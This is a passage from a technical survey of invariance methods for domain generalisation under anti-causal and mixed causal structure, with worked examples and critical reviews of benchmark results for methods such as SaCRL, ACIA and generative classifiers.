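Matching works well in the first model, where all three measurements contain the same disturbance and the third does not respond to the label. The weights are 2/7, 2/7 and −4/7, which add up to zero, so the disturbance cancels, as it did when we subtracted the brightness of an image's empty corner.

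In the second model, the average label falls from 1 in training to −1 in the target environment. Matching keeps the average prediction at 1, which is too high by 2 and adds 4 to the squared error. In the third model, the change in the observation moves the average label from 2 to −2. Matching keeps the average prediction at 2, which is too high by 4 and adds 16.

Chen and Bühlmann propose a method called conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM) for anti-causal problems with label shift. It first uses at least two labelled environments to find a predictor that satisfies conditional invariance on average, and uses the predictor's output as a stand-in for the label. CIRM then subtracts from each measurement the part that the stand-in accounts for, and matches averages only for what remains. In the worked example, the stand-in is proportional to X₁, and subtracting it leaves 0 for X₁ and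 X₂ − X₁ for X₂. The average of X₂ − X₁ is the environment's shift, whatever the average label is, so the constraint now affects only X₂. CIRM again requires labels from several environments, but still none from the target environment.

### When the cue depends on the label

In the running example, label frequencies are stable, but the environment's effect on colour depends on the label. Shape and colour each take the value + half the time in both training environments, so their averages do not change and MIR's penalty is zero.

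VIR does detect a change. If we code + as 1 and − as −1, both features have a variance of 1 in both environments, but their covariance is 0.4 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The difference between each covariance matrix and their average is therefore

± [[0, 0.05], [0.05, 0]],

and its square is 0.0025 times the identity matrix. The penalty is 0.0025γ(β₁² + β₂²), where β₁ is the weight on shape and β₂ the weight on colour. It falls equally on the two features, just as in ridge regression. Least squares gives weights of 0.29 and 0.60, and colour keeps the larger weight for every value of γ, so the predictor always follows colour.

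No other penalty based on these unlabelled data could do better without further assumptions. Shape and colour agree in 70% of cases in one environment and 65% in the other, and these rates would be the same if colour were stable and shape had become less reliable.

A few labels from the target environment could be enough to identify which feature changed. Ha and Chen study linear anti-causal models, adding a small number of labelled target examples to labelled training data and unlabelled target data. One change they consider is in how strongly the features respond to the label, as happens with colour. They prove that the number of target labels needed grows with the number of dimensions in which the environments differ, not with the total number of features. If the type of change is unknown, they fine-tune several models, each suited to a different type, and choose among them using a small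 labelled validation set from the target environment.

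## What if the causal structure is unknown or mixed?

Methods for anti-causal data assume that the label causes the observation. For some datasets, it is hard to tell whether this is true. Other datasets are mixed, with some features causing the label and others resulting from it.

### Objects and annotations

Suppose a photograph is labelled "cow". The label is a cause of the picture if it stands for the animal, and an effect if it stands for the word an annotator typed after looking at the picture.

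The object and the annotation are different variables in the chain object → picture → annotation, like the biopsy and the dermatologist's verdict discussed earlier. If Y is the object, the core features satisfy conditional invariance. If Y is the annotation, and annotators in every environment apply the same rule to the same visible features, those features satisfy predictive invariance.

The earlier X-ray example shows the difference. The shadow appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Suppose a radiologist writes "pneumonia" on 90% of the images with a shadow and 5% of those without one.

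| Quantity | Clinic, 50% ill | Screening, 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| P(shadow given disease) | 80% | 80% |
| P(disease given shadow) | 89% | 30% |
| P(shadow given annotation "pneumonia") | 94% | 74% |
| P(annotation "pneumonia" given shadow) | 90% | 90% |

A penalty for conditional invariance would keep the shadow if the labels recorded the disease, but discourage its use if they recorded the radiologist's opinion. The choice matters less when labels are unambiguous. If the radiologist wrote "pneumonia" on exactly the images with a shadow, the last two rows would be 100% in both places, and the shadow would satisfy both conditions. Labels such as "cow" are probably almost this unambiguous.

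Researchers disagree about the causal structure of even Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues generated the label from the digit, so shape causes the label. Wang and Veitch nevertheless call the benchmark anti-causal, and so do Behnam and Wang, because the label causes the colour. That is not enough to make it anti-causal, since the label also causes the cue in Behnam and Wang's own definition of the confounded-outcome structure. The two structures differ in how the label relates to the core features.

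### Causes and effects in the same dataset

Hospital records often mix the two directions, because some medical tests measure a disease's causes and others its effects. The chain X₁ → Y → X₂ from Arjovsky and colleagues shows that the invariance conditions can then select different features. Y equals X₁ plus noise, and both X₁ and that noise have variance σ², which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Given Y, X₁ has mean Y/2 and variance σ²/2, so its distribution differs between the environments. Given Y, X₂ has mean Y and variance 1 in both. Conditional invariance therefore excludes X₁, the cause of Y, and keeps X₂, its effect.

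IRM does the opposite, because only the regression on X₁ is the same in both environments. Neither feature satisfies marginal invariance, which is why Arjovsky and colleagues object to methods that match overall feature distributions.

Which feature is better depends on what changes in new environments. Using X₁ as the prediction gives a squared error of σ², which is 10 or 20, and using X₂ gives an error of 1. X₂ is much better if new environments differ only in σ². If a new environment can set X₂ to a million, as Arjovsky and colleagues allow, only X₁ is safe. Choosing a condition therefore requires knowing which of the graph's mechanisms will stay the same, not just the graph itself.

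Wang and Veitch warn that enforcing the wrong condition can increase a model's dependence on the factors it should ignore. They also describe a remedy, editing the images, that works for all three of their causal structures. If the edits change only the unwanted factors and cover every value those factors can take, forcing φ to give the same output for an image and all its edited versions recovers the best counterfactually invariant predictor.

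Someone has to know the unwanted factors to edit them. Brightening a retinal photograph is safe, but changing a bird's colour may change which species the image shows. Editing only some of the factors still helps, although networks sometimes memorise the edits they have seen and fail on others.

### How SaCRL chooses a condition

In their 2026 paper, Behnam and Wang propose to choose the condition from the data while learning the representation. Their method is called SaCRL, for Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning. It considers Wang and Veitch's three structures and computes a violation score for each:

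- V₁ measures the violation of conditional invariance (anti-causal).
- V₂ measures the violation of predictive invariance (confounded descendant).
- V₃ measures the violation of marginal invariance (confounded outcome).

Each score is an HSIC, which SaCRL computes from residuals for V₁ and V₂, as described earlier. The objective is to minimise

loss in the worst training environment + λ · softmin(V₁, V₂, V₃),

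where softmin = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βV₁) + e^(−βV₂) + e^(−βV₃)).

The soft minimum approaches the smallest score as β grows. During training, the gradient of each score V gets a weight proportional to e^(−βV). If the scores are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.06, the weights are 35%, 32% and 33% at β = 1, and 87%, 2% and 12% at β = 50. SaCRL starts from an ordinarily trained network and raises β gradually, so that one structure dominates the gradient only after the features have become informative. It finally selects the structure with the lowest score. In one test, using the hard minimum throughout training lowered the share of correctly chosen structures from 89% to 79.5%.

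The idea is that accurate features can satisfy the right condition but not the wrong ones. The environments must differ in P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X), or one of the conditions cannot be tested. Behnam and Wang suggest checking this before training and removing any structure whose condition is untestable. They also assume additive noise for V₁ and V₂, meaning that the residuals are independent of the variable used to compute them.

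### How often it finds the structure

Behnam and Wang first tested SaCRL on data generated from each structure, with ten measurements and three environments. It chose the intended structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 samples and at least 95% with 5,000. On confounded-descendant data with 2,000 samples, the share of correct choices rose from 71.5% with two environments to 89% with three and 96.5% with four.

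The equations for these data make the results hard to interpret. In the anti-causal data, the environment changes the amount of noise in all ten measurements. No weighted sum of them satisfies conditional invariance, because its variance given the label differs between environments. In the confounded-outcome data, the environment changes the noise in the core features, so they violate marginal invariance. The label depends on them in the same way in every environment, so they satisfy predictive invariance. Yet SaCRL identified this structure most reliably, possibly by using the other five measurements, which are effects of the label and whose overall distribution hardly changes between environments. The high accuracy shows that the scores can distinguish the three generators, but it gives little evidence that SaCRL finds the core features.

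A second test used ASIA, SACHS and ALARM, three published Bayesian networks (causal graphs with probabilities attached). Behnam and Wang chose a target variable in each and predicted it from its Markov blanket (its direct causes, direct effects and the other causes of those effects). They created environments by altering a hidden variable outside the blanket. On each of five such tasks, SaCRL was right in 15 to 19 of 20 runs, whereas always giving the same answer would be right on at most three of the five.

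None of these tasks is anti-causal, because that would require the target's Markov blanket to contain only the target's descendants. The tasks are also easier than a random selection would be, because Behnam and Wang intended to keep only those in which the competing condition clearly failed.

The experiments on real images used PACS, leaving out one of its four styles at a time and training on the other three. The margin in the table is the difference between the two largest weights, and the last column gives SaCRL's accuracy on synthetic data with similar margins.

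| Style left out | Structure chosen | Margin | Accuracy at similar margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Confounded descendant | 0.47 | 86% |
| Art paintings | Anti-causal | 0.28 | 65% |
| Cartoons | Confounded descendant | 0.17 | 65% |
| Sketches | Anti-causal | 0.38 | 86% |

The lowest score was significantly above zero in all four cases, so none of the three conditions held exactly. Behnam and Wang therefore describe each choice as the closest structure rather than the true one. They take the variation in the chosen structure between rows as a sign that the method responds to the data. But any two rows share two training styles, and it is hard to see why leaving out the photographs would reverse the causal relation between an object and its picture.

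The significance test is also supposed to flag cases where no structure fits. Behnam and Wang tried it on data in which X and Y influence each other. It flagged mixtures in which one direction was somewhat stronger, with average p-values between 0.01 and 0.03. It did not flag the most ambiguous case, in which the two directions were equally strong and the average p-value was 0.18.

### The selection rule on the running example

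In the running example, the objective favours colour over shape, a weakness that Behnam and Wang do not discuss. Colour satisfies marginal invariance exactly, so V₃ is zero. With a hard minimum and the error rate as the loss, the objective therefore equals each feature's error rate in the worst training environment, which is 0.20 for colour and 0.25 for shape. Raising λ does not help, because it multiplies zero for both features.

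The soft minimum favours shape slightly, because shape satisfies all three conditions when label frequencies are equal. This advantage is at most λ ln 3 / β. With λ = 1 and β = 50, it cannot exceed 0.022, which is less than the gap of 0.05. With λ = 5, the largest value that Behnam and Wang tried, the limit is 0.11, but the advantage comes close to it only if colour's other two scores are large. Without rescaling, both scores are below 0.003, and the advantage is below 0.01. (Behnam and Wang do recommend rescaling the scores, which could change the outcome.)

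SaCRL can therefore select colour and return the confounded-outcome structure, in which case its accuracy in the test environment is 10%. An extension that assigns a structure to each feature separately has the same problem, because colour alone has V₃ = 0.

On Colored MNIST, SaCRL selected the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs. A network's features usually mix shape and colour, and the mixture slightly violates all three conditions, so the selection depends on which violation is smallest. Test accuracy was still below 50%, so selecting the anti-causal condition did not stop the model from relying on colour.

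### Which assumptions exclude this case

The assumption about the diversity of environments allows the running example. Shape and colour agree more often in the first environment than in the second, so P(X), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) all vary.

The faithfulness assumption excludes the case where colour is independent of the environment only because the changes in colour within the two labels cancel. Faithfulness requires every independence in the data to follow from the causal graph, and this one does not, because the environment affects colour in the graph.

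This cancellation need not be a coincidence. It takes only equally common labels and a cue that changes symmetrically, and many people balance the labels on purpose. Near-cancellation is a problem as well. The theorem of Behnam and Wang bounds the probability of a wrong choice by

6 · exp(−nη² / 2048κ⁴),

where n is the number of examples per environment, κ² is the kernel's maximum value, and η is the lowest score that a wrong condition can have among accurate representations. With κ = 1 and η = 0.1, guaranteeing a 95% chance of the right choice takes about 980,000 examples per environment.

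For anti-causal data, faithfulness also conflicts with the noise assumption. In the graph Behnam and Wang use for their proof, the environment affects the label through a common cause, so faithfulness requires label shift. Without label shift, any feature that satisfies conditional invariance also satisfies the other two conditions, so the scores cannot be used to identify the anti-causal structure.

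But the additive noise assumption cannot hold under label shift when environments are separate hospitals. Suppose 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones come from hospital 1, and the rest come from hospital 0. Subtracting each label's average from the hospital number leaves residuals of 0.2 and −0.8 for ill patients, and 0.8 and −0.2 for healthy ones. Each value occurs with only one label, so the residuals depend on the label. The residuals of shape also depend on the label, so the two sets of residuals are dependent. Shape would therefore get a positive V₁ even though it satisfies conditional invariance exactly. A measure such as CIRCE, which does not need this noise assumption, might be a better basis for the score.

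The proof also assumes that the core features predict almost as well as the best predictor in the training environments. This is false in the running example, where dropping colour raises the worst training error from 20% to 25%. Whenever a cue is more informative than the core features, enforcing the right condition lowers accuracy, and SaCRL may select a wrong condition that lowers it less.

### Invariance within groups of environments

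Another possibility is that no single condition holds across all environments. Suppose a scanner's mark matches the label 90% of the time at hospitals A and B, and 10% of the time at C and D. Requiring conditional invariance across all four hospitals excludes the mark and leaves the model with shape, which is 75% accurate. But the mark is stable within each pair, so a model that knew which pair an image came from could use it to reach 90% accuracy.

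*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) builds on this idea with a method called MESSI. The model contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that decides from the image how much weight each expert gets. Each expert's features should satisfy conditional invariance only across the environments it serves:

φ_m(X) ⊥ E | Y, within group m.

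Nobody specifies the groups in advance. For each expert and label, training measures how much weight the router gives that expert in each environment. It then penalises differences between two environments' features more heavily if the expert has high weight in both. The penalty uses optimal transport, which measures how far one set of features must move to match the other. Other terms in the loss encourage the router to make confident choices and use all the experts, and encourage the experts to differ from one another.

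The published formula multiplies σ(αρ₁) by σ(αρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the expert's average weights in the two environments. If σ is the usual logistic function and α is positive, each factor is at least ½. The method then still aligns every expert across all pairs of environments with at least a quarter of the maximum strength, so it weakens the global condition without removing it.

Routing is harder at a new hospital, because the router has to infer from an image which group's rule applies, and no training data show how the mark behaves there. If the images resemble those from A and B but the mark behaves as it does at C and D, a model that follows the mark will be right only 10% of the time. A single global condition gives up the extra accuracy but avoids this risk.

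### Representation transplants

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, give up the search for one invariant representation and prepare for a range of possible new environments. They assume that an unobserved variable U affects both the observation and the label, and that the observation also affects the label. A prediction then combines two steps:

P(y | x) = Σ_u P(u | x) · P(y | x, u).

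The first factor, abduction, infers the hidden variable from the observation. The second, deduction, predicts the label from both. The assumption is that deduction is the same in every environment and that abduction can change.

One example is a panel of people who answer moral questions, where U is a person's moral outlook. Suppose that 80% of consequentialists and 20% of deontologists would answer yes to one question. If 70% of the panel are consequentialists and the rest are deontologists, 62% of the answers are yes. If only 30% are consequentialists, 38% are yes. But the first panel's data show only the 62%, which would also result if everyone had a 62% chance of answering yes. In that case, 62% of the second panel's answers would be yes too. The first panel's data therefore limit the possible results on a new panel but don't determine them.

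Jalaldoust and Bareinboim search through these possibilities with an operation they call a transplant. They start with features from a pretrained network and assume that simple linear functions of the features determine abduction and deduction. A transplant changes the features so that the new environment's abduction rule gives the same result for the changed features as the old rule gave for the original ones. It leaves the input to deduction unchanged. Applying a transplant to the training data produces an imagined dataset from a new environment.

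Training alternates between two programs, an adversary and a learner. The adversary searches for a transplant that fits the training data but makes the current classifier perform badly. The learner adds the resulting dataset to a collection and retrains the classifier to minimise its worst loss over the collection. This repeats until the worst loss stops changing. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the final classifier has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all environments that fit the assumptions.

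Jalaldoust and Bareinboim report 76% accuracy on the version of Colored MNIST with reversed colours, about what shape alone allows, compared with about 10% for ordinary training and IRM. But Arjovsky and colleagues obtained 66.9% with IRM, so the comparison probably depends heavily on how each method was tuned.

The assumed graph suits some annotated data, such as X-ray annotations by a radiologist who has also seen blood tests. The patient's condition then affects both the image and the annotation, and the image also affects the annotation. If the label is the disease itself, the label causes the image instead, and the assumption of stable deduction needs separate justification. The guarantee also requires that transplanted features from the training hospitals match features that occur at the new hospital, and vice versa. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim can encourage this match between training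 environments, but they acknowledge that nobody can check it for a hospital whose images are not yet available.

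## How well do these methods work in experiments?

IRM scores 21% on Colored MNIST in one paper and 85% in another. Most of this variation comes from how researchers built the data and chose the settings, so comparisons within a study are usually more informative than comparisons between studies. The most useful experiments change only the penalty.

### Matching the penalty to the task

Veitch and colleagues ran such an experiment on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on two tasks in which the unwanted factor was the reviewer's sentiment, measured by the star rating. In the anti-causal task, the model predicted whether the product carried the tag "Clothing" (boots, for example, usually don't). The product shapes what the reviewer writes, so the label causes the text. In the causal task, the model predicted whether readers had found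 the review helpful. Here the text causes the label.

Label and sentiment were each coded as 0 or 1, and they agreed in 30% of the training reviews for both tasks. The test sets had other rates of agreement. A model that predicts the opposite of the sentiment is right 70% of the time in training, but only 20% of the time if the agreement rate rises to 80%. Ordinarily trained models lost accuracy steeply as the rate rose, and at 80% agreement they did worse than guessing in the causal task. Under shift, the conditional penalty gave the best accuracy in the anti-causal task, and the marginal penalty gave the best accuracy in the causal task. Both penalties somewhat lowered accuracy on data like the training data.

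The training data may explain why the marginal penalty made the anti-causal model more sensitive to sentiment. Even a perfect classifier would predict the tag for 30% of reviews with one sentiment and 70% of those with the other, which violates marginal invariance. A model can lower the penalty by using sentiment to make these shares more equal. On the sentence-pair task with negation words, where the conditional penalty had helped the worst group, the marginal penalty did no better than ordinary training.

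This experiment is good evidence that the penalty should match the causal structure. But it did not cover label shift or unrecorded factors, because both labels were equally common in every test set and the unwanted factor was known and recorded for every review.

### Four datasets called Colored MNIST

The table compares four versions of Colored MNIST. "Match" is how often the colour agrees with the label or, in ACIA's version, with the digit being even.

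| Version | Labels | Match in training | Match in test | Labels flipped | Ordinary training | IRM | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 | 90%, 80% | 10% | 25% | 17.1% | 66.9% | – |
| Jiang and Veitch | 2 | 95%, 70% | 10% | 25% | 28.2% | 60.0% | ACTIR 70.3% |
| Behnam and Wang, ACIA | 10 | 75%, perhaps also 25% | 25% | None | – | 85.0% | ACIA 99.2% |
| Behnam and Wang, SaCRL | 2 | 90%, 80% | 10% | Unclear | 27.2% | 21.3% | SaCRL 45.2% |

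Jiang and Veitch kept the original design but made the training environments differ more from each other. ACTIR reached 70.3% accuracy, close to the 75% limit for a model that uses only shape. With ten labelled examples from the test environment, its accuracy rose to 85.3%, not far below the 90% that a model could reach by using the reversed colour. IRM stayed at 60%. MAML, a method that trains networks to adapt quickly to new tasks, also benefited from the labels, rising from 22% to 75%.

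Another version of the experiment used two simple features in place of images. Before adaptation, IRM and ACTIR both reached about 75% accuracy, and ordinary training reached 10%. After adapting with ten target labels, ACTIR reached 89% and IRM did not improve. Without target labels, ACTIR therefore outperformed IRM only in the harder image version, where colour is much easier to learn than shape.

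ACIA's 99.2% comes from a different task, in which the model has to identify the digit and the colour only hints at whether it is even or odd. A guess based only on colour would be right about 15% of the time. No labels are flipped, so the shape is enough to identify the digit, and neural networks have classified plain MNIST digits with about 99% accuracy since the 1990s. An ordinary digit classifier with no invariance penalty should therefore score about as well as ACIA. Behnam and Wang do not include ordinary training among their ten baselines, which score between 45% and 95.5%. Since ordinary training should beat all ten, the baselines' low scores probably reflect poor settings more than reliance on colour.

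It is also unclear whether the test environment was new. The two environments contain 60,000 and 10,000 images, which are also the listed sizes of the training and test sets. If the second environment was the test set, only one was left for training, and a penalty on differences between environments needs at least two. If the model trained on both, the test did not measure out-of-distribution accuracy.

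SaCRL scored 45.2%, the highest in its own comparison but below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common labels. CIRCE, which penalises violations of conditional invariance, scored 10.3% because it followed colour almost every time. Behnam and Wang attribute this to the training budget that all the methods shared. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty failed to remove colour with these settings, but it provides little evidence about what conditional invariance would achieve if training enforced it.

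They also attribute IRM's low score to the method enforcing the wrong condition. IRM scored 6 points below ordinary training, but results varied so much between the five runs that this difference has a standard error of about 8 points. SaCRL's 18-point lead over ordinary training is clearer, with a standard error of about 7 points.

### How researchers chose the settings

The data used to choose settings such as λ can affect the results as much as the method does. Jiang and Veitch chose their settings on a separate validation environment. In their Colored MNIST experiment, the link between colour and label was already reversed in that environment, with colour matching the label only 20% of the time. A model that followed colour would therefore score 20% on the validation data, and one that followed shape would score 75%.

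Labelled validation data of this kind could also be used for training. Across all three environments, colour would match the label (95 + 70 + 20) / 3 = 62% of the time, less often than shape. The best predictor on the pooled data would therefore follow shape even without an invariance penalty. An ordinary network might still learn colour first because it is easier, but training one on the pooled data would be a useful baseline for any method that relies on such validation data.

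For SaCRL, Behnam and Wang chose λ from four values by accuracy on the test environment. This oracle selection inflates results because it uses information about the shift that nobody has before deployment, and because it favours settings that did well by luck. Suppose that all four values of λ are equally good and that each average comes from five runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, as on Colored MNIST. The best of the four averages would look about 4.6 points better than it is. Ordinary training has no λ to choose, so it gets no such advantage.

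Selecting models on familiar data has the opposite problem, because it favours models that use the cue. It is still the most realistic choice when nobody knows what will change. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, chose all their settings this way, which makes their gains under shift more convincing.

### Tumour slides from several hospitals

Camelyon17 is closer to the X-ray problem. It contains small images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to tell whether the centre of each image contains tumour. The hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. The usual split uses three hospitals for training, one for choosing settings and one for testing.

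| Study | Ordinary training | IRM | ACTIR | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Veitch | 70.8% | 71.6% | 77.7% | ACTIR, 77.7% |
| Behnam and Wang | – | 52.0% | 60.5% | ACIA, 84.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 78.3% | – | – | Generative classifier, 90.8% |

ACTIR's lead of 7 points over ordinary training is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. ACTIR also improved fastest when fine-tuned on a few labelled images from the new hospital. But Li and colleagues got slightly better results with ordinary training than ACTIR did, even though their network was not pretrained and ACTIR's was. The choice of network and training procedure can evidently matter as much as the penalty.

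ACIA's result on Camelyon17 is harder to interpret, because Behnam and Wang give its accuracy as 84.4% in their table and 87.0% in their text. For Ball Agent, a simulation in which the model has to locate coloured balls, they give 99.98%, 99.72% and 99.97% in different places. The best baseline on Camelyon17 was LECI, which learns features that are independent of the environment, at 65.5%. But 57% of the images from the test hospitals show normal tissue, so always answering "normal" would be more accurate than six of the ten baselines. Two other baselines, DANN and REx, have identical values on all four of the paper's measures, which suggests a copying error.

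The listed sizes of the training and test sets also do not match the hospitals' image counts. The three training hospitals have 50,749 images and the two test hospitals have 34,115, but the listed sizes are 50,916 and 33,944, which are exactly 60% and 40% of their sum. The table may contain an error, or the images may have been split at random instead of by hospital. A random split would put images from every hospital in the training set, so the result would not show how ACIA performs at a new hospital.

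Even if the test was sound, ACIA's lead may not come from greater invariance. Behnam and Wang measured how much information the features carry about the hospital once the label is known, so a lower score means more invariance. ACIA's features scored 0.28 and LECI's 0.23, yet ACIA was 19 points more accurate. On Colored MNIST, DANN's features were almost perfectly invariant, with a score of 0.03, but its accuracy was only 45%. These comparisons fit the theory, since invariance alone does not make features informative.

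### Photographs, sketches and other styles

DomainBed is a collection of benchmarks in which a model trains on all environments but one and is tested on the one left out. Behnam and Wang used three of its datasets, PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. VLCS combines photographs from four earlier collections, and OfficeHome has 65 kinds of everyday object in four styles. They started from a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, kept its weights fixed, and trained only a few layers on top. The table gives average accuracy over the four test environments in each dataset.

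| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | CIRCE | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2% | 62.2% | 61.4% | 64.3% |
| VLCS | 74.3% | 74.5% | 72.8% | 78.7% |
| OfficeHome | 56.5% | 56.1% | 56.1% | 59.6% |

SaCRL had the highest accuracy in all twelve test environments, though again with λ chosen on the test data. Its lead disappeared in the one case where Behnam and Wang let the whole network train. With photographs as the test style in PACS, SaCRL reached 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. SaCRL had led by only 0.8 points on photographs with the network frozen, and fine-tuning raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 1.9 points. Behnam and Wang explain that the pretrained network already handles photographs well, which leaves little for any penalty to improve. That is plausible, but sketches would have been a better test, because SaCRL led by 2.9 points on them with the frozen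 network and accuracy was only about 40%.

In another experiment, Behnam and Wang used synthetic data in which the observation and the label influence each other, and made the training environments more and more alike. SaCRL's lead over ordinary training fell from 12.7 points to 7.0 when the environments were almost identical. Such similar environments provide the penalty with very little information about which features are stable, so part of the lead may come from other differences in training, such as SaCRL's focus on the environments with the highest loss or its choice of the best of several random starts. Running SaCRL with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged would show how much the penalty contributes.

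When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in 2021, they found that no method reliably did better than well-tuned ordinary training. More recent results for methods that enforce a fixed condition are broadly consistent with this. In SaCRL's comparison, the largest average gain over ordinary training from IRM, CIRCE or VREx (which penalises differences in loss between environments) was 0.2 points. In the 2025 study by Li and colleagues, two methods that give extra weight to examples an initial model gets wrong were about 12 points worse than ordinary training on Camelyon17. The clearest improvement over ordinary training in that study came from a method with no invariance penalty.

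### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns P(y | x) directly. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), how probable an observation is under each label, and then chooses the label with the highest P(x | y) · P(y). In an anti-causal problem, a generative classifier therefore learns in the causal direction, from label to observation.

For images, Li and colleagues train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images with a given label. To classify a new image, they add random noise, give the network one of the labels, and measure how accurately it predicts the noise. They repeat this with several noise samples for every label and choose the label with the lowest average error. For text, they train a language model on texts that begin with a marker for the label, and choose the marker that makes a new text most probable.

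The experiments test the method on five datasets. Waterbirds contains images of water birds and land birds, with the background as a cue. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a person is blond, with gender as the cue. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years. In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether a comment is toxic, with mentions of demographic groups as cues. The fifth dataset is Camelyon17, for which "shifted" accuracy in the table means accuracy at the new hospital. For the other four, it means accuracy for the worst-performing group.

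| Dataset | Shifted: ordinary | Shifted: best other method | Shifted: generative | Familiar: ordinary | Familiar: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% | 88.8% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| FMoW | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% | 51.1% | 62.8% |
| CivilComments | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% | 90.6% | 79.8% |

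The generative classifier performed best under shift on all five datasets, although its lead over the best alternative on CelebA was tiny. None of the alternatives enforces conditional invariance, so the study does not show how a well-tuned conditional penalty would compare. All models were trained from scratch, which may have disadvantaged ordinary training on natural photographs.

Li and colleagues attribute the generative classifiers' advantage to what they continue to learn during training. Once an ordinary classifier can use a cue to get most examples right, those examples produce almost no further error signal, so training does little to make it learn the core features. A generative classifier is trained to model the whole image or text, so it continues to learn from every example. On CivilComments, they found that for comments that fit the cue, the ordinary model's gradient quickly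 fell towards zero, while the generative model's rose slightly.

Model size does not seem to explain the generative models' advantage. The generative image models had 395 million parameters, against 26 million for the smallest ordinary network, but larger ordinary networks did no better than smaller ones on Waterbirds. Modelling the input is not enough either. On CivilComments, giving an ordinary classifier the extra task of modelling the text without knowing the label hardly changed its worst-group accuracy, which went from 35.7% to 35.4%, while a generative model of the same size reached 61.4%. Modelling the text separately for each label seems to be what helps.

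However, a generative classifier would make the same predictions as an ideal ordinary one if its probabilities were exact, because Bayes' rule turns P(x | y) into P(y | x). In the running example, it would rely on colour, as the best pooled predictor does. Any advantage must come from how the models learn from limited data, and it should be largest when the core features are nearly sufficient by themselves.

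Li and colleagues used simulated data to compare logistic regression, an ordinary classifier, with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative one. The label was +1 or −1, and the core feature equaled the label plus noise with standard deviation σ. A cue matched the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 other features were pure noise. With σ = 0.15, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the cue after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands to do the same. With σ = 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both familiar and shifted data.

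We can calculate the weights that discriminant analysis would reach with unlimited data. It divides the difference between a feature's averages for the two labels by the feature's variance within each label. If the cue is coded as +1 or −1, this gives

core weight = 2 / σ² and cue weight = 1.6 / 0.36 = 4.4.

With σ = 0.15, the core weight is 89, so the cue almost never changes the answer. With σ = 0.6, the weight is only 5.6, and the classifier is right about 63% of the time when the cue points to the wrong label. Generative classifiers therefore look most promising for tasks where a careful expert could classify nearly every case from the core features, and are a poor remedy where those features leave doubt.

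These methods also have practical drawbacks. On CivilComments, accuracy on familiar data was 11 points lower than with ordinary training. Li and colleagues call the computation needed to use diffusion-based classifiers "impractically high", since each image needs several passes through the network for every possible label.

Making only the final step generative takes less computation. In *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use an ordinary network to compute features, then model each label's features as a mixture of several bell curves. Images with the same label can then form separate clusters, such as one per hospital, so the network doesn't have to give them all similar features. The method also perturbs features that seem to carry spurious correlations. Long and colleagues report "comparable performance" to leading methods on five benchmarks,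 and consistent improvements when they added their classifier to existing methods.

They justify this approach with a theorem about the cost of invariance. If features and labels have the same joint distribution in every environment, the features can be no more informative than the least informative environment allows. The lowest possible training loss, added up over environments, must then rise by at least

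Σ_e [I(X_e; Y) − min I],

where I(X_e; Y) is the information that observations in environment e carry about the label, and min I is its lowest value in any environment. In the running example, this bound is 0.14, while dropping colour actually raises the total cross-entropy by 0.43.

A second theorem extends the argument to a new environment, where the best predictor that keeps environment-specific features is at least as good as the best one without them. This does not show that keeping such features is safe, because finding the best predictor requires knowing how they behave in the new environment. When colour reverses, for example, the best predictor reverses its use of colour, but this change cannot be learned from the training data.

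### Editing the cue when the model is used

Matton and colleagues change the trained model's input rather than the model itself. Counterfactual test-time augmentation uses a second language model to rewrite each text once for every possible value of the cue. When the task is judging mathematics solutions, for example, one version would end with a user who thinks the solution is correct and another with a user who thinks it is incorrect. The original model classifies all versions, and the method averages its predictions. If the rewriting is perfect, the average cannot depend on the user's original opinion, because either opinion would produce the same set of versions.

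The running example shows how this works. For an image with a + shape, the best pooled predictor gives label + a probability of 94% if the colour is + and 35% if it is −. The plain average is 65%, whatever the original colour was. This is the right answer with too little confidence, since shape alone supports 75%. To get exactly 75%, we have to weight each version by how often its colour accompanies a + shape in the training data:

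0.675 × 94.4% + 0.325 × 34.6% = 75%.

Matton and colleagues prove that such weights give the best predictor that ignores the cue whenever the core content and the cue are independent given the label. They also prove that any fixed weights rank the cases in the same order as this predictor and therefore have the same AUROC. In practice, small errors in the model's predictions could change this order when the cue is strong. For example, if the cue matches the label 95% of the time, the plain average is only 56% for a + shape and 44% for a − shape.

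The exact weights depend on the training data, which users of a language model rarely have, so Matton and colleagues estimate them from the probability the model assigns to each edited text. These estimates are correct only if the probabilities reflect the training data and all the edits read equally naturally. A clumsy edit would get too little weight for reasons unrelated to the cue.

Select-CTTA, the recommended version, uses unlabelled test examples to decide whether to trust the estimated weights. It reverts to a plain average if the cue has little effect on predictions, if one value of the cue gets most of the weight in nearly every example, or if the weights do not follow the relation between cue and label that the model's predictions imply. These checks can reveal some violations of the assumptions, but not all.

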